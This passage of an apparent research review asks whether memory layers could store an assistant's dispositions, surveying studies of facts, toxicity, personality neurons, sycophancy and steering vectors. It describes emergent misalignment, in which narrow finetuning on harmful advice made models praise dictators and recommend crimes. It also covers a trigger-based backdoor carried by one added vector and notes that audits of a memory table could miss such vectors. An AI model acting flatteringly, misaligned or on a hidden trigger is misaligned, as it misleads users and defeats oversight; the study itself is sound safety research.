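where p(i) is slot i's share of the retrievals in the new batch and b(i) is its share in the background. Goyal and colleagues estimated b(i) from the number of background batches that use the slot. In a later paper, the same team counted every background retrieval instead.

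The KL rule can reverse the ranking in the table above. Slot D receives 0.7% of the retrievals in the new batch. If it receives 0.1% in the background, its KL score is 0.007 × log 7, or 13.6 in the table's units. Slot A scores only 3.8, even if it receives one in a million background retrievals. TF-IDF gives D a score of zero because D is used in every background batch, whereas the KL rule ranks D first because it is used more than usual in the new batch. The KL rule could therefore change slots that affect almost everything the model writes, which would matter a lot for storing a disposition.

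Neither rule was clearly better in the experiments. When Goyal and colleagues taught the model TriviaQA facts, the KL rule led to slightly more forgetting, but on SimpleQA it led to more stable learning. The KL score only ranks slots, and it favours those that depart most from the background distribution, yet Goyal and colleagues attribute the TriviaQA result to the rule holding the model close to that distribution. Full finetuning is also a weak comparison here, since the model learned much less from it than in Lin and colleagues' experiments.

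In a follow-up with fuller numbers, *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained the same assistant on 60,000 questions from MedMCQA, a medical exam with four options per question. They tested three versions. The first replaced three feed-forward layers with memory layers, as before. The second kept the feed-forward layers and added the memory's output, scaled by a multiplier that started at 0.01 and could change during the preparatory training on OpenAssistant. In the third, the multiplier could also change during the training on exam questions. Each memory had 16,384 slots, of which 512 could change at each step.

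They measured forgetting with TriviaQA and the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Method | MedMCQA (%) | Wikipedia perplexity | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4 | 13.15 | 25.6 |
| Memory replaces layers, KL | 35.4 | 16.58 | 17.9 |
| Memory replaces layers, TF-IDF | 35.5 | 16.50 | 20.7 |
| Memory added, KL | 36.9 | 12.72 | 25.2 |
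| Memory added, TF-IDF | 34.6 | 12.77 | 25.5 |
| Memory added, trainable multiplier, KL | 37.8 | 13.14 | 22.3 |
| Memory added, trainable multiplier, TF-IDF | 36.9 | 13.46 | 24.5 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 15.47 | 19.3 |
| Full finetuning | 39.8 | 18.91 | 16.3 |

Replacing the feed-forward layers damaged the model a lot and taught it very little. Adding a memory alongside them preserved the model well but taught it less than LoRA or full finetuning did. This tradeoff is worse than the one Lin and colleagues reported, since their sparse method did not reduce learning.

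The plain added memory with TF-IDF learned almost nothing, gaining 0.2 points. Letting the exam training adjust the multiplier raised the gain to 2.5 points under the same rule. The first gain may therefore have been small because the memory's output was too weak, rather than because TF-IDF blocks broad skills, such as answering exam questions, that depend on slots in general use. All these gains are small. With 1,000 test questions and scores near 35%, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.5 points, though comparisons between methods may be more precise than this suggests because every method answered the same questions.

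The updates were also less sparse than the name suggests. Training ran for about 11,250 steps, and each step could change one slot in 32. If the selections were spread evenly, each slot would have changed about 350 times.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of sparse updates from that of the preparatory training on OpenAssistant. The preparatory training is more interesting for the question of dispositions. They trained the memory layers for two passes through 50,000 assistant replies, with no limit on which slots could change, while the model's original weights stayed frozen. If a memory layer can learn an assistant's manner, it could have done so at this stage. The tests would not have shown this, because they covered exam answers, Wikipedia text and trivia.

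### Other ways of writing to a memory

TF-IDF either selects a slot or leaves it alone. A softer method is to let common entries change a little and rare ones change more. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, do this with a phrase table like Engram's. They first find a change to the memory's output that makes the model state the new fact across several paraphrases. They then divide this change among the entries that the paraphrases retrieve, with a larger penalty λ for changing entries that belong to short or common phrases:

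minimise (total change − wanted change)² + Σⱼ λⱼ(change to entry j)²

Suppose a common phrase has a penalty of 1 and a rarer one has a penalty of 0.1, and the model retrieves both. The common entry then supplies about 8% of the wanted change and the rarer one about 83%. The penalties prevent the remaining 8% or so.

This worked well for facts. On CounterFact, a test that replaces true facts with false ones, the edited model gave the new answer to 99.5% of the original prompts and 97.0% of unseen paraphrases. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only slightly, from 86.8% to 85.2%. Plain finetuning of the same table at the subject's name reached 99.0% on the original prompts but only 59.1% on the paraphrases. This suggests that Li's entries failed under new wording partly because of how they were written, so the failure may not be entirely due to a limit of such tables.

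*Delta N-gram* (Wu, 2026) also provides some evidence of what happens when common entries are not protected. Wu trained a small network that turns each new document into changes to the phrase table in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next without calculating the usual errors and gradients. After 35,000 writes, the model's internal vectors had shifted considerably, even on general text.

Wu traced most of this shift to eight entries for pairs of formatting tokens, which appeared in every training example. The changes to these entries were 4 to 12 times as large as the original vectors. Undoing the changes removed more than 98% of the shift on maths problems in the second layer, where the table's output enters the model. It also removed an improvement in how well the model predicted those problems.

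This is the clearest sign so far that a few entries in a lookup table can affect text on many subjects. It supports the guess that entries for the fixed markers around each reply could carry a simple habit, such as always answering in German. But a shift in internal vectors is far from a recognisable disposition, and writing the entries taught the model little of what Wu intended. Afterwards, the model answered 12 fewer of 448 test questions correctly.

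The memory in Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), *MemSFT*, has no slots at all. It is a separate language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on biology, geoscience or law. At each token, a small network called a router mixes the two models' predictions:

p = (1 − λ) p_main + λ p_memory

Training pushes λ up on specialist text and down on general text, so the router serves roughly the same purpose as a background corpus. In one geoscience answer, λ averaged 0.99 on the numbers in the result and 0.20 on function words. With a 14-billion-parameter main model, the score on biology tasks rose from 6.6 to 42.9, and the average on general tests stayed at about 83. Full finetuning reached 41.2 on biology, but its general average fell to 51.8.

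The memory in this design is a whole language model, so it has enough capacity to hold a persona. The obstacle is the router. If it gives the memory little weight in everyday conversation, a persona stored there would rarely affect the replies. The result also doesn't show whether a table of slots could hold a persona.

### What the tests left out

These studies mostly check whether a model gives correct answers and predicts text well.

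| Study | New learning | Tests for damage |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | trivia, Wikipedia passages | general knowledge, school maths, common sense |
| Goyal and colleagues | trivia, short factual questions | general knowledge, school maths |
| Gupta and colleagues | medical exam questions | Wikipedia text, trivia |
| Cai and colleagues | changed facts | unrelated facts, general abilities |
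| Wu | news, a series of seven tasks | internal shifts on general text, earlier tasks |
| Wang and colleagues | biology, geoscience, law | maths, exams, regional knowledge, following instructions |

Wang and colleagues' instruction-following test comes closest to measuring a disposition. It checks whether a model obeys requests about the form of its answer. Full finetuning on biology cut the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 85.7 to 18.9, while with the separate memory the score was 85.4. The model's habit of following instructions therefore survived the new learning, but this doesn't show that the memory could store a new habit. Gupta and colleagues say they did not test instruction following, code or multi-step reasoning.

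Lin, Goyal, Gupta, Wang and their colleagues did not test whether the new learning changed a model's persona, its tendency to flatter or its willingness to refuse harmful requests, or try to write any of these into a memory. A low forgetting score is weak evidence that a model's character stayed the same, since the model could become much more flattering and still answer trivia just as well.

Lin and colleagues want models to learn more than facts. They say that for facts alone, the natural solution today is a system that looks up documents. They hope models will eventually get better at coding through experience, and learn from mistakes, feedback and their own reasoning. Lin's blog post about the work, *The Continual Learning Problem* (2025), compares the ideal system to an intern whom people can teach, and calls fact learning "table stakes" on the way to skills and more general experience.

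The post also says that paraphrases show a model which part of a sentence to learn, because the wording changes and the fact stays the same, but that it is much less clear what update a model should make after failing a coding problem. Feedback such as "don't agree with me so quickly" is also difficult to store, because it should change replies about poems, tax and business plans, and TF-IDF is likely to leave alone the slots those replies share.

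## Where facts and behavioural traits sit in feed-forward layers

Sparse memory finetuning will keep a trait out of a memory layer only if the trait depends on slots that ordinary text also uses. Memory layers replace ordinary feed-forward layers, where researchers have spent years looking for both facts and traits. Their findings offer clues about whether traits depend on such slots.

Their results are easy to over-read, because "flattery is in this layer" can mean three things. It can mean that a simple classifier, called a probe, can tell from the layer's activity whether the model is flattering someone. It can mean that altering the layer changes how flattering the model's replies are. Or it can mean that only this layer stores flattery, so no other part of the model could produce it. The first two can be true even if the third is false.

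### Ordinary layers also have keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that an ordinary feed-forward layer already has the form of a key-value memory. Leaving out constant terms, it computes

FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where x is the layer's input, kᵢ is a row of its first weight matrix, vᵢ is the matching row of its second, and f sets negative numbers to zero. Each pair of kᵢ and vᵢ belongs to one neuron and works much like a slot. Unlike a memory layer, however, an ordinary layer lets every neuron with a positive score contribute, and the weights don't have to sum to one. It also has far fewer pairs, 4,096 per layer in the model that Geva and colleagues studied.

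To find out what the keys respond to, researchers picked 10 random keys from each of a language model's 16 layers and searched its Wikipedia training text for the 25 passages that activated each key most. Graduate students then looked for patterns in the passages and found at least one for every key. A key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", one in the sixth to military bases, and one in the last to television programmes. Keys in the first nine layers mostly matched particular words, while keys in later layers more often matched topics.

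The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues turned each value into a ranking of possible next words and checked whether the top word was the one that came next in the passage that most activated its key. In the first ten layers this almost never happened. From the eleventh layer the rate climbed to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. In one clear case, the value's top word was "part" and phrases such as "owing in large" activated the key.

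A key-value pair like this is a small rule for what to write after a certain pattern, so it could store a fact or a verbal tic. Flattery has no fixed next word, but it might not need its own pair, because a layer's output usually combines many neurons. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, or roughly 400 to 2,000. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any single value. A layer could therefore push the model towards praise even if no single value is recognisably about praise.

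Geva and colleagues didn't report keys for anything like a user's mood, but their model was trained on Wikipedia text and was never trained to please users. They did find keys for topics, so a key can at least respond to something more general than a phrase.

More recent models have more complicated feed-forward layers, and many researchers now study them with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to reconstruct a layer's output from a few active features out of many thousands. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared these features with the layer's own keys and values. In one test on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, probes that used activations to predict properties of a text, such as its sentiment, scored 0.876 with the layer's own neurons and 0.879 with the autoencoder. Ye and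 colleagues also tested transcoders, which learn to imitate the feed-forward layer, and found that most of their features had no close counterpart in the original layer.

This suggests that researchers can reasonably look for traits in the neurons themselves. But the same test gave 0.837 for an untrained version of Llama with random weights, so reading a property from a layer is very weak evidence that the model uses that layer to produce it.

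### Tracing a fact through the model

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used interventions instead, in a method called causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the start of a factual statement such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and ran it three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and they record all its activations.
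2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model usually fails to answer "Seattle".
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one activation from the clean run.

The importance of that activation is how far it brings the right answer back:

effect = P(Seattle, restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream in the 15th layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

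Meng and colleagues then repeated the restorations while holding the feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring the residual stream in the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring it in higher layers still did. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about the Space Needle at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the position where the model predicts the answer. They also edited facts by writing a new key-value association into one of these layers, which worked well.

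Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found little evidence that edits work better in the layers that tracing picks out, which casts doubt on the idea that tracing shows where the model stores its facts. For 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already knew, they compared the tracing effect in each layer with the success of an edit there. The correlation was close to zero in most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) in the sixth, where such edits are usually made.

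The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. This comparison is a slightly weak test of tracing, because edits succeeded more than 96% of the time on average in every layer tested except the last, which left little variance to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, where one would expect the fact's location to matter. Across all the tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

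They suggest this happens because each layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Changing a fact by editing a layer doesn't show that the layer stored it before the edit.

This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to put a trait in a memory layer, because training may be able to write a new version of the trait outside its present location. It also means that a successful attempt would be weak evidence of where traits normally sit. Hase and colleagues caution that they tested only simple facts and that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

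### Toxic values in GPT-2

Toxicity is a convenient trait to start with because it often shows up in single words. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained a probe to recognise toxic comments from the residual stream of GPT-2 medium, with 94% accuracy. The probe is itself a vector, so they searched the feed-forward layers for values that point in a similar direction. Several of the closest matches made swear words more likely, and another made "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant" more likely.

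These values affected what the model wrote. On prompts chosen to elicit toxic text, GPT-2 scored 0.453 on an automated measure of toxicity. Subtracting one of the toxic values from the residual stream in the last layer lowered the score to 0.305.

Lee and colleagues then trained the model to be less toxic with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of continuations and makes the preferred one in each pair more likely relative to the other. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the toxic values hardly changed. Every weight vector in the model kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means the same direction.

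The training had made GPT-2 use those values less, but it had not removed the model's capacity for toxicity. Small changes in earlier layers shifted the residual stream so that it matched the toxic keys less closely. When Lee and colleagues made seven of those keys ten times as large, toxicity went back up to 0.458, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

This matters for memory layers because the table's output could move the residual stream towards or away from keys in later layers, even though sparse memory finetuning can't change which slots a text retrieves. The finetuning could therefore make the model more or less toxic even if the table held nothing toxic. A test that looked only for toxic values in the table would miss this effect.

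GPT-2 could also spread the shift across its inactive neurons, because they keep a small negative weight and slight changes to many of their values added up. A memory layer can't do this because slots that an input doesn't retrieve contribute nothing.

Lee and colleagues attributed the fall in toxicity to weaker activation of the toxic values. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested that explanation in four models. In each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO and changed nothing else. If the change in those neurons were the main cause, toxicity should have fallen nearly as far as it does under DPO.

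| Toxicity score | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 toxic neurons changed | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| All toxicity-reducing neurons changed | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

The 256 neurons accounted for between 2.5% and 24% of the effect. DPO had changed activations slightly throughout the feed-forward layers. Between 52% and 58% of neurons moved the residual stream away from the toxic direction, and the rest moved it towards that direction. The small difference between the two groups made the model less toxic.

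Changing all the neurons in the larger group reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and achieved 85% and 94% of DPO's reduction in Llama and Gemma. It makes sense that this sometimes beat DPO, since it left out the neurons that counteract the reduction. The intervention is also very blunt, because it changes over half of all the feed-forward neurons.

Even toxicity, a trait closely tied to vocabulary, therefore seems to be spread widely, at least when DPO changes it. Sparse memory finetuning instead makes larger changes to a few chosen slots. Sparse changes might still produce the same behaviour as DPO, because subtracting a single vector also made GPT-2 much less toxic. Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO may have made small changes everywhere because it penalises departures from the original model.

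### Personality neurons

Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons behind the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extroversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct the same questions under opposite instructions, such as to be extroverted or introverted. They counted a neuron as related to a trait if the share of tokens that activated it differed by more than 10 percentage points between the two instructions. Around 20,000 neurons met this threshold.

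They then removed the instructions and changed the neurons directly, strengthening those for extroversion, for example, and silencing those for introversion. ChatGPT rated how strongly the replies expressed each trait. The average was 9.43 out of 10, compared with 9.61 after finetuning the model with LoRA. Five human judges ranked the two methods about equally. The changes also had believable side effects. When the neurons for neuroticism were strengthened, the model's replies expressed anxiety about its explanations, and it did worse on general tests.

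So researchers can change a model's personality through feed-forward neurons. It is less clear whether the neurons store that personality, because Deng and colleagues found them by giving the model a personality in the prompt. Setting the neurons to similar values may just recreate the state that the prompt produces. A detailed written description of the trait also scored 9.43, which fits this explanation.

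It is also unclear where the neurons are. Deng and colleagues found most of them in the deeper layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *Beyond Static Personas* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same questions, 10% threshold and model, but found the highest concentration in the middle layers. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) used a different method and found two clusters, in layers 6–11 and 16–19. These results give little reason to choose a memory layer's position based on where personality neurons have been found.

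Harada and Hamada also tested whether being able to read a trait inside the model means being able to control it. They asked the model which of the five traits each of 60 statements from a personality questionnaire described. They then set the neurons for a wrong trait to very high values and those for the right trait to very low ones. For some traits, the prediction of a probe on the residual stream switched to the wrong trait in over 80% of cases. The model's own answer changed less often, in about half of cases at most, and sometimes to a trait they hadn't targeted.

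The success with the probe is less impressive than it sounds, because the edited neurons were in the same layer that the probe read, so the edits changed its input more or less directly. The weaker effect on answers came from changing 30% of the neurons across the whole model. Changing neurons in only one layer had almost no effect on answers. This seems a bad sign for storing dispositions in a memory layer, which usually occupies only one to three blocks.

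However, the task was to name traits, and a person can recognise shyness in a questionnaire without being shy. Harada and Hamada also intervened only as the model produced its first token, while Deng and colleagues changed how whole replies were written. And Harada and Hamada only amplified existing neurons, whereas training can search for whatever change to a layer works best. A single layer's failure here therefore doesn't show that a trained layer would fail.

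Wei and colleagues raise a different possibility, that a single trait involves different neurons in different situations. They sorted the questions into 30 topics and identified each trait's neurons separately within each topic. On a two-dimensional map of the results, the largest distance between topics for one trait was about as large as the distance between traits.

I do not put much weight on the map, which reduces hundreds of thousands of dimensions to two. Choosing neurons with a cut-off also exaggerates differences, because a neuron at 9% in one topic and 11% in another counts for only one of them.

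The better evidence is that using topic-specific neurons slightly improved control. Wei and colleagues estimated which topics each new question resembled and strengthened mainly the neurons for those topics. This raised the average score on Deng and colleagues' test from 9.43 to 9.59, mostly because openness rose from 8.50 to 9.63. Scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness got slightly worse.

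If traits work this way, a memory layer might store conscientiousness as many narrow entries, one for how to behave with money, another for travel plans, and so on. A rule that protects common slots would treat each entry much like a fact. But the trait could then be missing from any topic the training data left out.

### Attention heads

All the studies of traits so far looked mainly at feed-forward layers, so they were unlikely to find traits anywhere else. Each attention layer has several heads that run in parallel, each with its own way of weighting earlier positions. Some of the best evidence that these heads play a role in traits comes from emergent misalignment, in which finetuning a model on harmful examples from one narrow area makes it behave badly much more broadly.

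Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, finetuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with LoRA, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each copy, they estimated the direction in the residual stream that separates misaligned answers from good ones. They then copied the output of each finetuned attention head, one at a time, into the original model and measured how far it moved the residual stream in that direction. Three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five for all three copies.

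They also did the reverse, replacing the top five heads' outputs in each finetuned model with the original model's outputs. The table shows how often the models then gave misaligned answers, based on 16 answers to each of nine prompts.

| Misaligned answers | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
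| Five random heads from the same layers replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed just as coherent, and scores on a short mathematics test barely changed. Haseeb and Tahir also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between the finetuned models. On average, the swapped-in outputs had 59–119% as much effect on a model's preference for misaligned answers as its own outputs did. The heads seem to have similar functions in all three models, even though each model was finetuned on a different kind of bad advice.

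This is strong evidence that one can change misalignment through a few heads, but much weaker evidence that the heads store it. Haseeb and Tahir searched only attention heads, although LoRA had changed the feed-forward layers too. A head's output also depends on the residual stream it reads, so the heads may be passing on something harmful that an earlier feed-forward layer added. Replacing the heads' output would remove it in that case too.

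A small exploratory experiment tested both attention heads and feed-forward layers. The experimenter took a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained to give bad medical advice, divided it into 784 attention heads and 224 blocks of feed-forward neurons, and searched for the smallest useful set to restore from the original model. The selected set contained 17 heads and no feed-forward blocks. With those heads' outputs copied in from the original model, the finetuned model gave safe answers to 27 of 36 new medical questions, compared with 3 before the change and 30 for the original model.

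The experimenter reports that the finetuning changed only feed-forward weights. If so, this would be a clear case of a behaviour stored in one kind of component and changed through another. But the search began by shortlisting the 200 parts that the finetuning had changed most, and heads with unchanged weights should have been unlikely to make that list, so it is hard to be sure what the finetuning changed. The questions were all medical, so the result is weak evidence about misalignment in other areas.

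The same experimenter looked for the parts of an assistant that support flattery. On questions with two possible answers, the assistant chose the flattering one 97% of the time. Switching off nine attention heads and three feed-forward blocks reduced this to 78%, while its score on a science test fell by only three points. Feed-forward layers therefore seem to contribute to flattery, but most of it remained.

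A probe detected flattery most clearly in layer 21, but the parts of the model that affected it most were several layers earlier. Storing block 18's feed-forward weights at very low precision cut flattering answers to 44%. Some of that drop is general damage to the model, since random guessing would give 50% and the science score also fell by 25 points.

These results do not rule out storing dispositions in memory layers. If attention heads in the later half of a model carry a disposition to where it affects the answer, a memory layer in an earlier block could supply that disposition without replacing the heads.

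### Knowing something and using it

Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, could affect behaviour by changing either what a model represents or how it uses those representations. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six models before and after post-training. The tasks included judging whether a German text came from a person or an AI, and whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were true.

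Probes separated true from false negated statements almost perfectly in every model, even before post-training. Several models still answered badly at that stage, and post-training fixed this. Probes also did well on authorship, but the models' answers were poor, and post-training made them worse on average. In both cases, the models already contained the information, and post-training mainly changed how it affected their answers.

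A small amount of data caused such a change. Laubrock finetuned one model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with and without about 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgements of news texts. The added examples improved its judgements of newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed them on chat messages, where it tended to call the human ones artificial. Probe results on the texts themselves changed little.

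Judging authorship is a skill rather than a trait, but flattery could plausibly work the same way. A model may already represent that a user is wrong and still agree with them. Training it to flatter would then require very little new content, only a change in how it uses that information. The change might fit in a small part of a memory layer, provided it reached the right place.

Laubrock built hybrids from the lower layers of one version of a model and the upper layers of another to find which layers held the weights behind each change. In the two models with suitable intermediate versions, the weights behind the change in authorship judgements were in the early layers, and those behind the change for negated statements were in the middle layers.

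The same method can swap only the attention blocks or only the feed-forward blocks between a flattering model and the candid model it came from. This would compare the two kinds of component more fairly than a search through attention heads alone. Even if the flattery moved with the feed-forward blocks, it might still depend on the attention blocks.

Laubrock also swapped the models' internal states at different parts of the prompt. From about the middle layers onward, swapping the states at the question and the cue to answer, which came after the text, transferred the change in the answers, but swapping the states at the text itself did not. Laubrock relates this to earlier comparisons of models before and after chat training, which suggest that much of what the training adds is concentrated at the fixed markers around each message.

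This could be a weakness of sparse memory finetuning. Lin and colleagues used web text as their background corpus, and it contains few chat markers, so slots that the model retrieves mainly at those markers would look rare. Training the table on conversations could then give these slots some of the highest scores, and changing them would affect every reply. Adding ordinary conversations to the background corpus should largely prevent this.

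## How one added vector can carry a disposition

If training changed the slots that a model retrieves at chat markers, those slots could add much the same vector to the residual stream in every conversation. Researchers often do something similar on purpose. A steering vector is a fixed vector v that they add to the residual stream h while the model runs, multiplied by a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

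Adding the vector doesn't change the model's weights. Someone who wanted a more cautious assistant could add a vector for caution in every conversation, whatever the subject. Lee and colleagues made GPT-2 less toxic this way, using a negative α to subtract a vector. Training determines which vectors a memory layer adds, so it matters whether the layer ever learns a single vector when it could have learned something more complicated.

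### Training that learned one direction

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that one added vector can often carry a disposition. They trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on several tasks that require out-of-context reasoning, which means acting on information that a model learned in training and that is absent from the prompt.

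In one task, the model learned to choose between two options in invented scenarios. The right answer was always the riskier option, though none of the examples contained this rule. Wang and colleagues then tested whether the model would identify itself as a risk-taker. They also trained a version that always chose the safer option.

Two other tasks were about facts. In the first, the model learned the distances and directions between a codenamed city, such as "City 12345", and other cities. It then had to give the city's real name and answer questions about it. In the second, it learned the inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless six-letter name and then had to describe the function, for example as 3x + 2.

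They used LoRA only on the feed-forward layers, training either all of them or just the last matrix of one. Training the best single layer worked at least as well as training all of them. For risk-taking, the best layer was layer 22, slightly below the middle of the model. On cities and functions, training every layer produced almost no out-of-context reasoning, probably because the model overfitted its training examples.

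Wang and colleagues then recorded the vector that the single-layer LoRA added to its layer's output at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about naval history. In all three tasks, nearly every pair of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1. LoRA can add different vectors for different inputs, but here it had learned to add vectors along a single direction for both texts.

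Cosine similarity ignores length, so this doesn't show that LoRA added the same amount everywhere. It could have added a lot at one token and hardly anything at another, or reversed the direction. To check, they averaged the added vectors and used the result as a constant steering vector. That vector still produced out-of-context reasoning on the function task, though less reliably than LoRA.

The direction for caution was partly readable. The ten words in Gemma's vocabulary whose vectors matched it most closely included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, but also "clarinet". The direction for Tokyo had no recognisable matches.

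Finally, they trained a steering vector directly, without LoRA. The vector did at least as well as LoRA on all three tasks. They suggest that the model already represents concepts such as risk and Tokyo, and that both kinds of training lead it to activate them.

### Where the vector has to go

Wang and colleagues added the directly trained vector for risk-taking at the last token before the model's answer, whatever the prompt was about. They added the vectors for cities and functions only at the tokens of the codename. This is close to the difference between a disposition and a fact. Either can be a single vector, but a fact's vector is needed only when its subject comes up.

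A memory layer could copy both arrangements. Slots that respond to "City 12345" could hold the vector for Tokyo, and slots that respond to the end of a prompt could hold the vector for risk.

However, Wang and colleagues chose these positions by hand. LoRA had no such restriction, and on the fact tasks it also added its direction to the passage about Nelson. The experiment therefore shows that a vector at the codename is enough for a fact, but not that training would confine the vector there. A model that always favoured Tokyo slightly could still pass a test about City 12345.

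The result for risk has a limit too. The experiment scored the model on whether its most likely next token was correct, so adding the vector once, just before the answer, was enough. An assistant's disposition has to last through a long reply, and usually through several.

For functions, training from different random starting points produced vectors that were not very similar to one another. They also differed from the obvious candidate, which is the model's activation for a phrase such as "divide by four" minus its activation for the codename. Many different vectors can therefore have the same effect. If this also holds for dispositions, training wouldn't need to find one particular vector, and an auditor who searched a memory table for a known vector could miss a different one that worked as well.

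### A constant vector with a conditional effect

A fixed vector can carry a disposition that is active only under certain conditions. Wang and colleagues tested this with a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. They trained a vector to make the model take risks when the trigger was present and play safe otherwise. They added this vector at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, and the model followed the rule almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind.

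Their explanation is that the trigger's tokens may already carry some information that points towards risk, and the added vector changes the query at the last token so that attention picks up this information, which is absent without the trigger. When they restored the original model's queries at the last token in every layer, the backdoor stopped working, which they call preliminary evidence.

The model did not generalise from the backdoor, though. The out-of-context test measured whether it could report having one, and it did worse than the original Gemma. LoRA also failed, so we can conclude little about steering vectors in particular from this failure.

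The backdoor result still matters for flattery, because a disposition to flatter people who seem unsure of themselves is conditional. The memory layer might not need to detect the condition. It could add the same vector every time, and attention in later layers could detect signs of doubt in the user's message.

### The same vector in a memory layer

Each head of a memory layer performs its own lookup and averages the values it retrieves, with weights that sum to one. Suppose training adds the same vector d to the values of some slots and leaves the rest alone. If p is the share of the weight that falls on the changed slots, the head's output becomes

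y′ = Σᵢ wᵢVᵢ + pd = y + pd

If training changed every slot, p is 1 and the shift is the constant d described earlier. If the changed slots hold 10% of the weight, the shift is 0.1d. In the model Lin and colleagues used, each head retrieves 32 slots per token, so three changed slots would hold roughly 10% if the weights were about equal. The layer has four heads, and if it sums their outputs, their shifts add up too.

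Training could compensate for a small share by writing a larger vector. If the slots hold 10% of the weight and each store 10d, the shift is d again. But the share varies between inputs, so the same slots would produce a shift of 3d on a prompt where they hold 30% of the weight, and no shift on a prompt that retrieves none of them.

The gate then makes the effect depend on the input in a second way. With g(x) = silu(xW₁), the addition to the residual stream is

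p(d ⊙ g(x)) W₂

Suppose d is (1, 1) and p is 1. An input with a gate of (2.86, −0.14) turns the shift into (2.86, −0.14), and an input with those gate entries swapped turns it into (−0.14, 2.86). These two vectors are nearly at right angles, so an identical change to every value can push the model in quite different directions. For the push to be steady, d would have to act mainly through entries where the gate is open for most inputs, and a trained gate may or may not have enough of them.

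The layer is also limited in which vectors it can add. In Lin and colleagues' model, a value has 1,024 numbers and the residual stream has 2,048, so the layer's output can cover at most half of the dimensions. For a randomly chosen steering vector, the layer would be unable to reproduce about half of the squared length. This seems a minor problem if many different vectors can have the same effect.

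All this shows what a memory layer can represent, which is different from what training would find. There is some reason for optimism, or for worry, in how training changes the values. Under SGD, the optimiser that Lin and colleagues preferred for their sparse method, each token changes the value of a retrieved slot i by an amount proportional to

−wᵢ (g(x) ⊙ W₂e)

where e lists how much the prediction error would rise if each number in the layer's output went up slightly. Only the weight wᵢ differs between the slots of one head, so a token pushes all of them in the same direction. If a thousand flattering replies all call for a similar change in the output, the slots they retrieve will pick up a similar vector without anyone arranging it.

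Two things work against this. With a million slots, training could reduce the error by storing each example separately, much as Gemma seems to have overfitted when Wang and colleagues trained all its layers. TF-IDF also mostly selects slots that ordinary text rarely uses, so p would be close to zero on most unrelated prompts, except perhaps at chat markers.

### Vectors for bad behaviour

The best evidence that one vector can broadly change a model's behavior comes from emergent misalignment. In the original 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, a model finetuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

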